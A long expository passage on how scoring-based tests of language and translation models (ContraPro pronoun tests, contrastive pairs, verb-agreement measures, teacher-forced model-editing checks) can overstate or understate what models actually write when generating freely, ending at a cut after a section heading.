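Yoshida and colleagues extended exact search to LLaMA-7B, a general-purpose model, and to Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of it trained to follow instructions. They gave each model 1,000 prompts, and the most probable response was empty for 70.7% of them with LLaMA-7B, 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco. The drop makes sense, since Alpaca and Guanaco had learned from examples in which the user always gets a full response.

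Some of the non-empty responses were not sensible. Alpaca's most probable response to 46 prompts was a placeholder meaning "no output", Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt, and the original model often repeated the prompt. The original model's non-empty responses were mostly to factual questions with a single answer, while the prompts for which Alpaca and Guanaco had an empty response were generally open-ended. This fits the comparison of translation with grammar correction. Training on instructions reduces the problem but does not remove it in models of this size.

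It is less clear whether wide beams still harm translation. *Salute the Classic* (2024), which trained Llama 2 models to translate from German to English, concluded that the beam search problem may not apply to large language models. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026), Dalal, Hallak and colleagues tested beam search on reasoning questions with three 7-billion-parameter models. When the model's own probabilities guided the search, it did not help at any width. Their explanation is that the more candidates a search compares by a noisy score, the more likely it is to pick one because its score is too high. They calculate that the largest useful width grows exponentially with (Δ/σ)², where Δ is the quality advantage of correct paths over incorrect ones and σ is the noise in the score. A wider beam is therefore more useful when the scorer is more reliable.

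### What carries over to sampling

Chat systems have since dropped beam search. Aboulalaâ describes the norm in 2026 as sampling with a temperature and a cut-off called top-p, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Sampling doesn't search for the most probable text, so it can't make a search error, and it returns an empty answer only as often as the model's probabilities imply. Part of the problem remains, because temperature and top-p alter the probabilities used for sampling, while a scoring test usually uses the unaltered ones.

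How much they differ depends on the settings. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set the temperature to 1 by default for developers, though they don't disclose what their own chat products use. DeepSeek reports a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. Here is what those two values do to the four verbs that could follow "The keys to the cabinet" in the earlier example:

| Verb | Scored probability | At temperature 0.6 | With top-p 0.95 as well |
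|---|---|---|---|
| are | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| exists (wrong) | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| exist | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| is (wrong) | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 |

The sampler no longer writes "is", the only error the scoring test covered. It still writes "exists" in 18% of cases, so the share of wrong verbs falls from 30% to 18%.

The alterations can also change which of two whole texts is more probable. At a temperature of 0.6, the best text in the tree, "b c", drops from 0.36 to 0.329, while "a c" rises from 0.30 to 0.331 and overtakes it. This happens because temperature is applied to one token at a time, so it strengthens the lead of "a" at the first step regardless of the high probability of "c" after "b". Adding a top-p of 0.95 removes "d" after "b", which raises "b c" to 0.337 and makes it more probable than "a c" again.

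Instruction tuning does more than these settings to make chat models' answers uniform. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) examined how models choose a number from a range and found that instruction tuning concentrated the choice on a few numbers, sometimes on just one. With 30 numbers to choose from, adding a top-p of 0.95 made little difference by comparison. A scoring test that uses the tuned model's probabilities captures that concentration and misses only what the sampler adds.

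If a scoring test compares single tokens after the same prefix, its result is the same at any temperature, because temperature never reorders the tokens within one distribution. For longer stretches of text, the tester has to recompute both scores with the sampler's settings.

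## How large is the gap in machine translation?

The clearest measurement of the gap comes from English-to-German translation in 2023. One system wrote the correct German pronoun for "it" 47.8% of the time when translating freely, and 72.2% of the time when testers supplied the reference translation up to the pronoun. A second system, trained on different documents, reached about 71% either way. The two systems had performed almost equally on an ordinary scoring test.

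### The pronoun test

These figures come from ContraPro, the test that included the bat example. Müller and colleagues built it automatically from film subtitles. A program matched each English "it" to a German "er", "sie" or "es", worked out which noun the pronoun referred to, and discarded the many cases where it could not do this reliably. From the rest, the researchers drew 4,000 cases for each German pronoun, 12,000 in all.

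When the program swapped in the wrong pronouns, it also changed possessives such as "seine" to match, because a model can easily reject an ungrammatical sentence. The variants are therefore mostly grammatical German, and are wrong only because the pronoun doesn't match the noun it refers to. In the bat example, that noun ("eine Fledermaus") is in the previous sentence.

The noun that the pronoun refers to is in the same sentence in 2,400 cases, one sentence earlier in 7,075, and further back in 2,525. A system that translates each sentence in isolation has to guess in the last two groups, which make up 80% of the test. Its best guess is "es", the most common counterpart of "it" in the training data by a factor of four. One sentence-level system from 2018 passed 85% of the items that required "es", 31% of those that required "sie", 17% of those that required "er", and 44% overall. The best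 system with access to the preceding sentence passed 60%.

As Müller and colleagues cautioned, these scores don't show what the systems would write, especially when they have to translate the context themselves.

### From scoring to generation

Post and Junczys-Dowmunt (2023) turned ContraPro into a generation test in *Escaping the sentence-level paradigm in machine translation*. The system translates the passage, and a program counts the output as correct if it contains the right pronoun and neither of the wrong ones. For "You took the statue out? No, it wasn't there", the program accepts "Nein, sie war nicht da", because "Statue" is feminine in German, and rejects the same sentence with "er".

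The translation systems were transformers trained on two kinds of text. The parallel data was mostly web text that already had a translation. The back-translated data was German web text that a machine had translated into English, so the German that the systems learned to write was not machine-generated. All the systems trained on both kinds, but they differed in which kind supplied whole documents and which supplied only single sentences.

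| Source of whole documents | Scoring, all cases | Free generation, noun in another sentence |
|---|---|---|
| None (sentence-level system) | 50.0% | 33.2% |
| Parallel data | 71.6% | 41.9% |
| Both | 76.5% | 47.8% |
| Back-translated data | 77.9% | 70.5% |

The last two systems differ by 1.4 points in the scoring test and by 22.7 points in what they write. Overall quality measures did not show the difference either. On news text, both systems scored 62.1 on COMET, a measure trained on human ratings of translations. The sentence-level system's 33.2% is no better than guessing, since always writing "es" would be right in 32.6% of these cases.

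The two columns cover different cases, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the gap. The generation figures leave out the 2,400 cases in which the noun is in the same sentence, which are easier for most systems. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt report those cases separately for two systems: 74.3% for the one with both kinds of documents and 73.2% for the one with only back-translated documents. Weighting the groups by size gives generation figures of about 53% and 71% for the whole test, so the gap between scoring and generation is about 23 points for the first system and 7 for the second.

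The first system's trouble is that it writes "es" too often. These are the generation results by pronoun, again for nouns in another sentence:

| Source of whole documents | es | sie | er |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 94.3% | 29.9% | 20.7% |
| Back-translated data | 88.8% | 64.7% | 58.8% |

### Supplying the reference's prefix

Post and Junczys-Dowmunt then repeated the generation test with forced decoding, in which they fixed the output to the reference up to the word before the pronoun and let the system write the rest. They did the same for French, using a similar test of 14,000 cases in which the system has to choose between masculine and feminine pronouns.

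| Source of whole documents | German, free | German, forced | French, free | French, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel data | 41.9% | 67.5% | 60.4% | 72.0% |
| Both | 47.8% | 72.2% | 62.5% | 74.7% |
| Back-translated data | 70.5% | 71.1% | 77.3% | 75.7% |

These two conditions can be compared directly, unlike scoring and free generation, because they use the same trained system, cases and rule for counting successes, and both let the system write any pronoun or none. Only the text before the pronoun differs, so that difference must account for the 24.4 points that the system with both kinds of documents gains in German. The forced figure estimates the chance of success after the reference's prefix alone, while the free figure estimates the whole of the earlier sum over prefixes.

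Some of the drop in free generation could come from correct translations that the program counts as failures. A system might reword the sentence so that it needs no pronoun, but this system rarely does, since it produced "es" in 94.3% of the cases that called for it. It might also choose a noun whose gender differs from that of the reference's noun, which would make a different pronoun correct. The system trained on back-translated documents could do the same, yet it loses only 0.6 points in free generation. Unless that system's nouns match the reference much more often, most of the other system's drop consists of real errors.

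Post and Junczys-Dowmunt suggest that the system overuses "es" because the word is so frequent in the training data. Frequency alone doesn't explain why the problem largely disappears when the system is given the reference's prefix. They point out that parallel web data contains machine translations, and many of those were probably made one sentence at a time, with pronouns chosen without regard to context. A system trained on such documents could learn that "es" tends to follow text that reads like machine translation. It would then overuse "es" after its own output but not after a human reference, though they did not test this possible explanation.

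The French results follow the same pattern, but the differences are smaller, at about 12 points for the two systems that learned from parallel documents. For the third system, the reference's prefix lowered the result slightly, from 77.3% to 75.7%. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt note that forcing a model to continue from wording it did not produce is unnatural and may put it in an unfamiliar context.

### How reliable are the generation figures?

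Looking for a particular word is a crude way to judge a translation, because it can penalise a correct sentence that has no pronoun and reward a pronoun that refers to something else. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt consider small differences unreliable for this reason, but their spot checks suggested the large ones were real.

The problem is worse where a word has synonyms. They also converted a German-to-English test of ambiguous words, such as "Absatz", which can mean "heel" or "paragraph". All the systems passed 97% to 98% of the items by scoring but produced the expected word in only 70% to 78% of cases, an apparent gap of 20 points or more. *Context in Neural Machine Translation* (Popescu-Belis, 2019) describes a 2018 competition in which the testers checked translations of such words against known correct and incorrect ones, and the best system got 93% right. The systems and sentences were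 different, but the result suggests that much of the apparent gap arose because the simpler rule rejected acceptable words.

Post and Junczys-Dowmunt fed whole passages to the sentence-level system, which had never trained on passages, and its scoring accuracy for German rose from 50.0% to 69.0%. Its generation figures also rose, from 33.2% to 46.3% in German and from 22.5% to 62.3% in French. They write that generation showed no such gain and treat this as a warning sign about scoring tests, but that is hard to reconcile with these figures. They also had to estimate which part of the system's output belonged to the tested sentence, because the system had not learned to mark sentence boundaries. The forced-decoding experiment is better evidence for a gap.

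In other comparisons, scoring and generation showed the same trends. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt trained ten English-to-German models of different sizes, from 146 million to 977 million parameters. Between the smallest and largest models, accuracy rose from 65.2% to 75.5% by scoring and from 58.4% to 69.4% by generation, with only small reversals in between. *Diving Deep into Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation* (2020) also found that access to context improved a system's handling of pronouns, both in its output and on a scoring test.

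Scoring and generation tests are less certain to agree when the training data changes. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt used public data to train another system on back-translated documents. It scored higher on ContraPro than the version trained on their own data (83.4% against 77.9%) but wrote the right pronoun less often (64.3% against 70.5%). A developer who relied on the scoring test would have picked the system that got fewer pronouns right.

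### What human judges found

People can judge a pronoun against the noun the system itself chose, which removes one weakness of word matching. In *A baseline revisited*, Majumder, Lauly and colleagues (2022) had professional translators check 250 ContraPro cases in which the noun was in the previous sentence. The translators saw both English sentences with their machine translations and marked whether the system had translated "it" correctly.

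| System | Scoring, all cases | Correct according to translators |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level | about 50% | 28.1% |
| Larger, reads the preceding sentence | 78% | 71.8% |
| Smaller, distilled from the larger one | 73% | 61.6% |

Here too, only the scoring column includes the easier cases, so the difference between the columns is not a clean measure of the gap. With 250 cases, sampling error alone is about 6 points either way. The translators agreed closely on the larger system's pronouns (0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) and less closely on the distilled system's (0.66). Majumder and colleagues attribute the lower agreement partly to fatigue.

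The human check confirms that the systems with context write better pronouns. The larger system beat the sentence-level one by 44 points according to the translators and by 28 in the scoring test. The scoring gap is smaller partly because that test includes cases that need no context. The larger system's 71.8% is close to what the best German system of Post and Junczys-Dowmunt achieved in free generation. So a system can pass most of ContraPro and also write most of the pronouns correctly.

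The distilled system had learned to imitate the larger one's translations. Majumder and colleagues write that it did better than its scoring result suggested, but their figures don't clearly support this. The distilled system kept 82% of the larger system's improvement in the scoring test (23 of 28 points) and 77% according to the translators (33.5 of 43.7 points).

An earlier human check shows how many correct translations word matching can miss. Popescu-Belis reports that organisers of the 2018 competition tested each of 16 English-to-German systems on 200 uses of "it" and "they". A program approved the 1,150 translations that matched the reference, an average of 72 per system, and sent the other 2,050 to human judges. The best system got 157 of its 200 pronouns right, and several others got more than 145. Matching alone would probably have rejected many of these correct pronouns. The test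 covered more varied uses than ContraPro, including ones where "it" refers to nothing, so the share of valid alternatives was probably higher.

### Translation by large language models

The systems described so far are all historical. Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis (2025) report in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* that, by 2025, most entries in the main annual translation competition used large language models. They tested twelve models on English-to-French passages, such as one about seeing a river again. As with "Auto" and "Wagen", the right pronoun depends on the noun already chosen, with "la" following "rivière" and "le" following "fleuve". The models received the first sentence in both languages. In one task they chose between two translations of the second sentence, and in the other they wrote their own.

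The models answered in words, and the testers never looked at the probabilities of the two translations, so this was not a scoring test in this report's sense. Answering in words adds a new source of error. Llama 3.2, for example, almost always picked the same position in the list, whichever translation was there, and so got 50%. The best model, GPT-4o, chose correctly on 97% of items when prompted to reason step by step, and on 88% to 92% with simpler prompts.

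Step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-4's accuracy in choosing pronouns from 90–95% to 88%, but raised the BLEU score of its translations from 49 to 53. These results can't show how large the gap between choosing and writing is, because Ataee and colleagues scored the translations on overall similarity to the reference and did not count correct pronouns. A single wrong pronoun barely changes such a score. *Beyond the Sentence* (2025), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which automatic scores stayed high even when the models received random text as context.

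Scoring tests also remain in use. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, ran ContraPro on four open models:

| Model | Accuracy by scoring |
|---|---|
| EuroLLM 9B | 87.8% |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 84.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 73.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 69.9% |

Each model received up to five preceding English sentences and their reference translations. This is close to the 2023 forced condition, in which German systems that differed by more than 20 points in free generation scored almost the same. The figures therefore don't measure how often these models would write the right pronoun after translating the context themselves.

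Maka and colleagues had a practical reason to use scoring. To find out which parts of a model help it connect a pronoun to its noun, they had to change one part at a time and repeat the test. A full search of the largest model would have taken 13,440 runs at 26 minutes each, and even their shortcut required 400. They also converted ctxPro, a set of generation tests, back into scoring tests. *You Are What You Train* (2025) describes ctxPro as covering pronouns, the choice between formal and informal "you", and verbs that English leaves out but other languages need.

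On the converted test of omitted verbs in German, the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM unexpectedly scored lower (58.1%) than the 1.7-billion-parameter version (88.0%). The researchers took the wrong answers from other test items without checking that they fit grammatically, and chose how many to use by trying them on the smaller model. Without a generation test, we can't tell whether the larger model would write the wrong verb more often.

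Newer generation tests address some weaknesses of word matching. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) uses sentences about a person whose gender only the preceding sentence reveals. The test's official rule accepts any output that contains no word of the wrong gender, even an empty translation, so the researchers also required a word of the right gender. Averaged over eight languages, accuracy on this stricter measure rose from 47.0% without context to 67.5% with it, and to 72.9% when the prompt also gave explicit instructions. Even then, the models failed to produce the right form in more than a quarter of cases.

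*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) avoids rewarding lucky defaults, such as the habit of writing "es". It gives a model two versions of a text, one about a woman and one about a man in the same profession, and counts a success only if both translations have the right gender. A model that always writes the masculine gets half of the individual translations right but none of the pairs. Scores on pairs were considerably lower than scores on individual translations. In Italian, the models never translated "mechanic" with the feminine form, "la meccanica".

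Researchers also use human judges. In *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026), models translated short texts into Arabic, Russian and Romanian, and the test was whether the pronouns still made clear how many people were in the text. Translations with high quality scores often failed. A later section covers the use of feedback on pronouns to train models, as in *Balancing Global Quality and Pronoun-Specific Feedback for Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2025).

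None of these recent works compares free and forced generation on the same cases, as Post and Junczys-Dowmunt did. The 24-point difference comes from a 2023 translation system with a particular kind of training data, so it can't serve as an estimate for the large language models that translate today.

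## Can a scoring test make a model look worse than its output?

A scoring test can report errors that a model hardly ever makes. Vamvas and Sennrich showed this by testing English-to-German translation systems for a mistake nobody would expect of them, replacing an ordinary noun with "Ding" (German for "thing"). Some systems failed about 5% of the test items, although machine translations very rarely contain this error.

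### Testing for errors that systems don't make

Vamvas and Sennrich tested two errors that a translation system is unlikely to make. The first is using "Ding" ("thing"), which German speakers often say when they can't think of the right word. A translation system doesn't forget words this way, and the habit is rare in its training data. The second is using the genitive after prepositions that take the dative ("seit des Tags" for "seit dem Tag", "since the day"), which people do when they try too hard to be correct. For comparison, they also tested two errors that translation systems do make. These are leaving out a whole clause and dropping the negative prefix "un-", which turns "unerwartet" (unexpectedly) into "erwartet" (as expected).

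They built each test twice, once from human references and once from new translations of the English sentences by four commercial systems. They then scored two kinds of system, a standard transformer with 270 million parameters and a smaller one, with 51 million, distilled from it. These are the shares of items passed, averaged over three training runs:

| Tested error | Standard, human references | Standard, machine references | Distilled, human references | Distilled, machine references |
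|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ding" for a noun | 99.1% | 99.9% | 94.7% | 98.7% |
| Genitive for dative | 95.4% | 99.9% | 91.2% | 99.6% |
| Dropped "un-" | 94.0% | 96.7% | 78.3% | 93.9% |
| Dropped clause | 75.5% | 87.7% | 71.3% | 86.3% |

When machine-written references replace human ones, the distilled systems' failure rate falls from 5.3% to 1.3% for writing "Ding" and from 21.7% to 6.1% for dropping "un-". The "Ding" failures are false positives, because the systems don't make that error when they translate. It is less certain whether the "un-" failures are false positives too, because that error does occur and Vamvas and Sennrich don't count how often it appears in the systems' own translations.

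One item shows how a false positive comes about. The English sentence is "Yesterday evening, the committee wanted to vote on the appointment." A distilled system translated "committee" as "Ausschuss" and "appointment" as "Ernennung". The human translator had chosen "Gremium" and "Personalie", which are good German but improbable under the model. The scores are average log-probabilities per token:

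| Text | Correct noun | "Ding" instead |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | −3.61 | −2.34 |
| Machine-written reference | −0.09 | −1.25 |

The system fails the first pair, but it would have written neither of those texts. The failure shows only that "Personalie" was even less probable than "Ding". The system passes the second pair, in which the machine-written reference is word for word its own translation.

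### Measuring the distance from the model's own text

Distributional discrepancy is the name that Vamvas and Sennrich give to the measure of resemblance described earlier, which compares the model's own translation with the test sentence it rates higher. Over all n items, the average is:

discrepancy = (1/n) × Σ [score(own translation) − max(score(reference), score(variant))]

For the committee sentence, the difference is −0.09 − (−2.34) = 2.25 with the human reference and 0 with the machine-written one. Over the whole "Ding" test, the discrepancy for the standard systems was 1.2 with human references and 0.3 with machine-written ones. For the distilled systems, it was 2.5 and 0.7. A discrepancy of 2.5 means that a token in the model's own translation is typically about 12 times as probable as one in the test sentence, and 0.7 means it is about twice as probable.

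The measure is meant for comparing test sets on one model, because different models' scores aren't necessarily on the same scale. The difference between 1.2 and 2.5 is therefore weak evidence that distilled systems are further from human text. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016), which introduced the method that produced these systems, provides better evidence. In that method, the teacher translates the training sentences with beam search, and the student learns from those translations instead of the human ones.

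Kim and Rush measured how well their student models predicted human references using perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 8 equally probable tokens. An English-to-German student trained on human translations had a perplexity of 8.2, while a student of the same design trained on the teacher's translations had a perplexity of 22.7. The second student therefore gave human references a log-probability about 1.0 lower per token. Yet it translated better, with a BLEU score of 18.9 against 14.7 under greedy decoding. It assigned its greedy output 16.9% of the probability on average, compared with 0.9% for the first student.

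Distillation concentrates a student's probability on the kind of translation its teacher writes. This helps when the student generates text but hurts when it scores human text, which was never a target in its training. The same effect might explain Majumder and colleagues' impression that their distilled pronoun system was better than its scoring result suggested.

### Do machine-written references remove the hard cases?

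A higher pass rate could also mean that the new test is too easy. Vamvas and Sennrich kept a machine-written reference automatically if it contained the same tested word as the human one, and checked it by hand if it contained the word from the contrastive variant instead. They dropped the item if the reference contained neither. One dropped item is a question about why Judah lost its land and temple. The human translator wrote "mitsamt dem Tempel" (along with the temple), which offers a chance to use the wrong case. The commercial system wrote "und seinen Tempel" (and its temple), which doesn't. Dropping such items cut the genitive test from 3,404 items to 635, and the "un-" test from 408 to 180.

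Vamvas and Sennrich accept that this probably removes difficult examples, but they consider the bias desirable because the test should resemble what a system writes. The distilled system's own translation of the Judah sentence also avoids "mitsamt", so it has no chance to get the case wrong. The argument is weaker when the tested system would have used the difficult word but the commercial system did not.

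The released test sizes allow a rough check of how much the missing items matter. In the dropped-clause test, the number of items fell only from 1,104 to 1,025, while the distilled systems' failures fell from about 317 to about 140. If both versions use the same English sentences, the 79 missing items can account for at most 79 of the roughly 177 fewer failures, and the new wording must account for the rest. The "Ding" test lost no items overall. The "un-" test lost 228 items and its failures fell from about 89 to 11, so the missing items could account for the whole improvement. The 93.9% may therefore be too favourable, and the 78.3% may be too harsh.

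Tests with machine-written references can still reveal faults. Vamvas and Sennrich also tested a state-of-the-art combination of systems on their published collection, DistilLingEval, which covers eight kinds of error with machine-written references. The combination passed at least 99.8% of the items for seven kinds of error but only 87.1% for dropped clauses. The measured gap between distilled and standard systems also depends on the references. For subject-verb agreement, the distilled systems trailed the standard ones by 5.7 points on human references and by 1.3 points on machine-written ones.

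More recent work confirms that letting machines select test items can favour the models under test. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, had large language models check English and Quebec French sentence pairs on which native speakers had already voted. Among the pairs that most speakers supported, ten open models scored 18.9 points lower on those the main checker rejected than on those it accepted. Removing all the rejected pairs raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random made no difference. The models' ranking hardly changed. DistilLingEval selects items differently, but its selection also depends on a machine's choice of words.

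Human references are still useful for testing how well a translation system continues from wording it would not have produced, and Vamvas and Sennrich recommend human-written pairs for this purpose. Systems have to continue from such wording because some customers prescribe terminology and some tools let a person type the beginning of a sentence.

### The choice of verbs

A test of verb agreement covers only some verbs, and the model may handle those better or worse than the verbs it tends to generate. In the earlier toy example from Newman and colleagues, the model prefers the correct form of "be" (probability 0.60 for "are" and 0.05 for "is") but the wrong form of "exist" (0.10 for "exist" and 0.25 for "exists"). Whether that is a good result depends on what the tester wants to know.

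Newman and colleagues distinguish two questions. One is whether the model can conjugate any verb that fits the slot, which they call systematicity. The other is whether the verbs it is likely to write have the right form. Write c for the text before the verb, ℓ₊ for the right form of a verb ℓ, and ℓ₋ for the wrong form. They compare three measures:

- The usual test gives a verb 1 point if P(ℓ₊ | c) > P(ℓ₋ | c) and 0 otherwise, and averages over a few hand-picked verbs.
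- The equal-weighted test gives points in the same way but averages over a long list of verbs.
- The model-weighted test divides the total probability of the right forms by the total for right and wrong forms together: Σ P(ℓ₊ | c) / Σ [P(ℓ₊ | c) + P(ℓ₋ | c)], where both sums run over the long list.

If the usual test includes only "be", the model scores 1. The equal-weighted score is 0.5, because the model gets one of the two verbs right. The model-weighted score is 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70, which is the chance that a sampled verb has the right form.

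The researchers applied these measures to several models, including GPT-2 with a list of 1,265 verbs and BERT with 980. BERT fills a gap using the words on both sides of it, so it is not a text generator in the usual sense. The table gives results for simple sentences, such as "The pilots laugh", and for clauses inside another sentence, such as "the pilots laugh" in "The mechanic said the pilots laugh".

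| Construction | Model | Usual | Equal-weighted | Model-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentence | GPT-2 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Simple sentence | BERT | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Clause inside a sentence | GPT-2 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Clause inside a sentence | BERT | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

The first two measures both average zeros and ones, so they are directly comparable. The usual test overstates how systematically the models conjugate, by up to 24 points in these rows. The model-weighted figures are on a different scale, because a narrow win for the correct form counts in full on the first two measures but lowers the model-weighted score. GPT-2's 0.96 means that if one sampled from the model and looked only at the listed verb forms, about 96% would agree with their subjects. Because the scales differ, it doesn't prove that the usual test understated GPT-2's performance by 7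 points.

Even the model-weighted figure can be too low. GPT-2 might continue "The officer" with "experience is overwhelming", where "experience" is a noun, but the measure counts it as a wrong verb form. This mainly affects sentences in which the verb directly follows the subject, so it may be part of why GPT-2 scores only 0.90 on simple sentences.

A single sentence shows how an unlucky choice of verbs lowers a score. BERT had to fill the gap in "The senators that the skater ___ are young." The usual test tried "like", "hate" and "love", and BERT got two of the three right, for a score of 0.67. But the verbs it found most probable were different ones:

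| Verb | Right form | Wrong form |
|---|---|---|
| meet | 0.200 | 0.048 |
| encounter | 0.057 | 0.023 |
| see | 0.057 | 0.019 |

All three would have passed. But the correct forms have only 78% of the probability in this table, so samples restricted to these verbs would be wrong more than a fifth of the time.

Models generally did better on probable verbs. For verbs after an object relative clause ("The senators that the skater likes are young"), sampling from BERT's whole distribution gave the right form 91% of the time. Sampling from only the most probable 60% of the distribution raised this to 97%. A top-p cut-off in a chat system should have the same effect.

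### Minimal pairs as tests of knowledge

None of this makes scoring tests useless, since a researcher may want to know what a model has learned rather than what it will write. The best defence of minimal pairs (sentences that differ in one grammatical respect) for this purpose comes from the account of messages and mistakes by Hu and colleagues. For a correct sentence g with message m and a faulty sentence u whose most likely intended message is m′, they derive

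log P(g) − log P(u) ≈ log P(m) − log P(m′) + log K − log ε

where ε is again the small probability of a mistake and K is the number of different mistakes possible at that point. If the messages are the same, only the last two terms remain. Their sum is positive, so a model that has learned the rule should give the correct sentence the higher probability, however odd the message.

If the messages differ, as with "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge", the equation shows how much more probable the faulty sentence's message must be for that sentence to score higher. With invented values of 0.01 for ε and 10 for K, it must be more than 1,000 times as probable. A test with poorly matched pairs can therefore underestimate what a model has learned.

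Hu and colleagues tested the account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As it predicts, the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, generally less strongly when their meanings were less alike. The difference in log-probability also correlated with the difference in how acceptable people found the sentences. On this account, a single probability threshold need not separate correct from faulty sentences, because messages vary so much in probability. Critics, including Leivada and colleagues, had argued that a model with knowledge of grammar should be able to separate them with such a threshold, without needing pairs.

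The same equation explains the false positive with "Ding". A message includes the choice of words as well as the meaning. Replacing "Personalie" with "Ding" introduces the error but also substitutes a common word for a rare one, so the message terms don't cancel. Unfamiliar wording does less harm when it affects both sentences equally. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) rebuilt a standard set of English minimal pairs with common, rare and very rare words, using words from the same frequency range in both sentences of a pair. They scored seven base models from the Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma-4 and Mistral families. Very rare words made sentences much less probable but lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 2.6 points. Accuracy stayed stable on agreement and similar word-form rules, and fell most where the correct choice depended on a property of a particular word, such as whether a verb takes an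 object.

Other researchers doubt that choosing between two sentences is a good measure of knowledge. Vázquez Martínez and Yang (2026), in *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models*, note that young children can't reliably judge grammar, so specialists in child language study what children say. They propose judging models similarly, by how the models use "the" and "a" in recorded conversations between mothers and two- to three-year-olds. But their method still measures the model's probabilities after human-written text, so it doesn't show how the model would carry on a conversation of its own.

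Output can also improve while scoring results stay flat. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026, *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*) trained small models on speech addressed to children, then rewarded them for the kinds of utterance that draw certain reactions from caregivers. The most effective reward favoured utterances whose structure a caregiver would reuse in reply. It raised the estimated probability that a generated utterance was grammatical by 6 to 8 percentage points, but brought no reliable gain on two collections of minimal pairs, so those pairs alone would not have shown the improvement. Liu and colleagues note that the models may have changed what they produce without learning new rules. The rules that improved may also not have been among those the pairs test, since the pairs overlap only partly with the errors children make in speech.

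### Predicting the direction

A scoring test makes a model look too good if the choices in the test are easier for the model than the ones it faces when it writes, and too bad if they are harder. A tester can look for the difference in three places:

| Feature of the test | Model looks too good | Model looks too bad |
|---|---|---|
| Text before the tested word | The model chooses better after the reference's wording than after its own | The reference's wording is unfamiliar and leads the model to choose worse |
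| Wrong alternative | The model's usual error isn't in the test | The model practically never writes the tested error |
| Words tested | The model handles them better than the words it tends to write | The model handles them worse and rarely writes them |

A human-written reference can make a model look better or worse than its output. Human wording improved one system's pronoun choices on ContraPro by 24 points, but it also made distilled systems seem to write "Ding". The exaggeration is clearest when the test targets an error that the model practically never makes, because nearly every failed item is then a false positive. A high failure rate on such a test suggests that the same references may exaggerate other errors too. When the features conflict, the rule gives no answer, and the tester has to count errors in what the model writes.

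## Do tests of large language models have the same problem?

Two common kinds of test overstate how well large language models answer on their own. When researchers change a fact stored in a model, they often check the change by feeding the model the new answer token by token. Editing methods score about 96% on this check, but for one model the average fell to 38.5% when it had to generate the answer itself. Multiple-choice exams also overstate performance, but much of the inflation comes from showing the options in the prompt, even when the model writes out its answer.

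### Teacher forcing in tests of model editing

Model editing means changing a fact stored in a language model without retraining it. The researcher supplies a question, such as "To whom was Grete Stern married?", and a new answer, such as "Horacio Coppola". An editing method then adjusts a small part of the network until the model gives that answer. ROME rewrites weights in one layer of the network, and MEMIT does so in several. FT-M fine-tunes the model on the new fact, and MEND trains a second network to predict the weight changes. GRACE and WISE add a memory that takes effect when a question resembles an edited one.

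To test an edit, researchers usually feed the model the question followed by the new answer. The score is the share of positions in the answer where the model assigns the correct token the highest probability. Although this test has no contrastive variant, it uses teacher forcing, so a wrong choice at one position doesn't affect the next.

This can earn a failed edit most of the marks. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, point out that after "Massachusetts" a model may expect "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. Suppose that the new answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", that each word is one token, and that the model gets only the first word wrong when the tester supplies the rest. By itself, it might write any of these:

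| The model's own answer | Positions right with teacher forcing | Positions right in its own text | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard University | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | no |
| Illinois Institute of Technology | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | no |
| MIT | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | yes |

Teacher forcing gives 75% in every case. Without teacher forcing, the wrong answer "Illinois Institute of Technology" still gets 75%, because the score counts matching positions and this answer shares words with the right one. "MIT" is correct but gets no credit, because it has no matching positions.

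Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared this test with a more realistic one. They drew 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets and edited only facts that the model had got wrong, starting from a fresh copy of the model each time. In the realistic test, the prompt contains task instructions, the model writes by greedy choice until it produces a stop token, and another language model judges the answer. These are the results for Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 model from Meta:

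| Editing method | Usual test | Free answer |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0% | 61.1% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% |
| Average | 96.8% | 38.5% |

The usual test hardly distinguishes the methods, which all score between 92% and 100%. It ranks GRACE above ROME, although GRACE almost never produced an acceptable answer. Scores also fell on two older editing benchmarks, so the new questions are not the main reason for the fall. The averages over three models fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact.

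### Leaked words and leaked length

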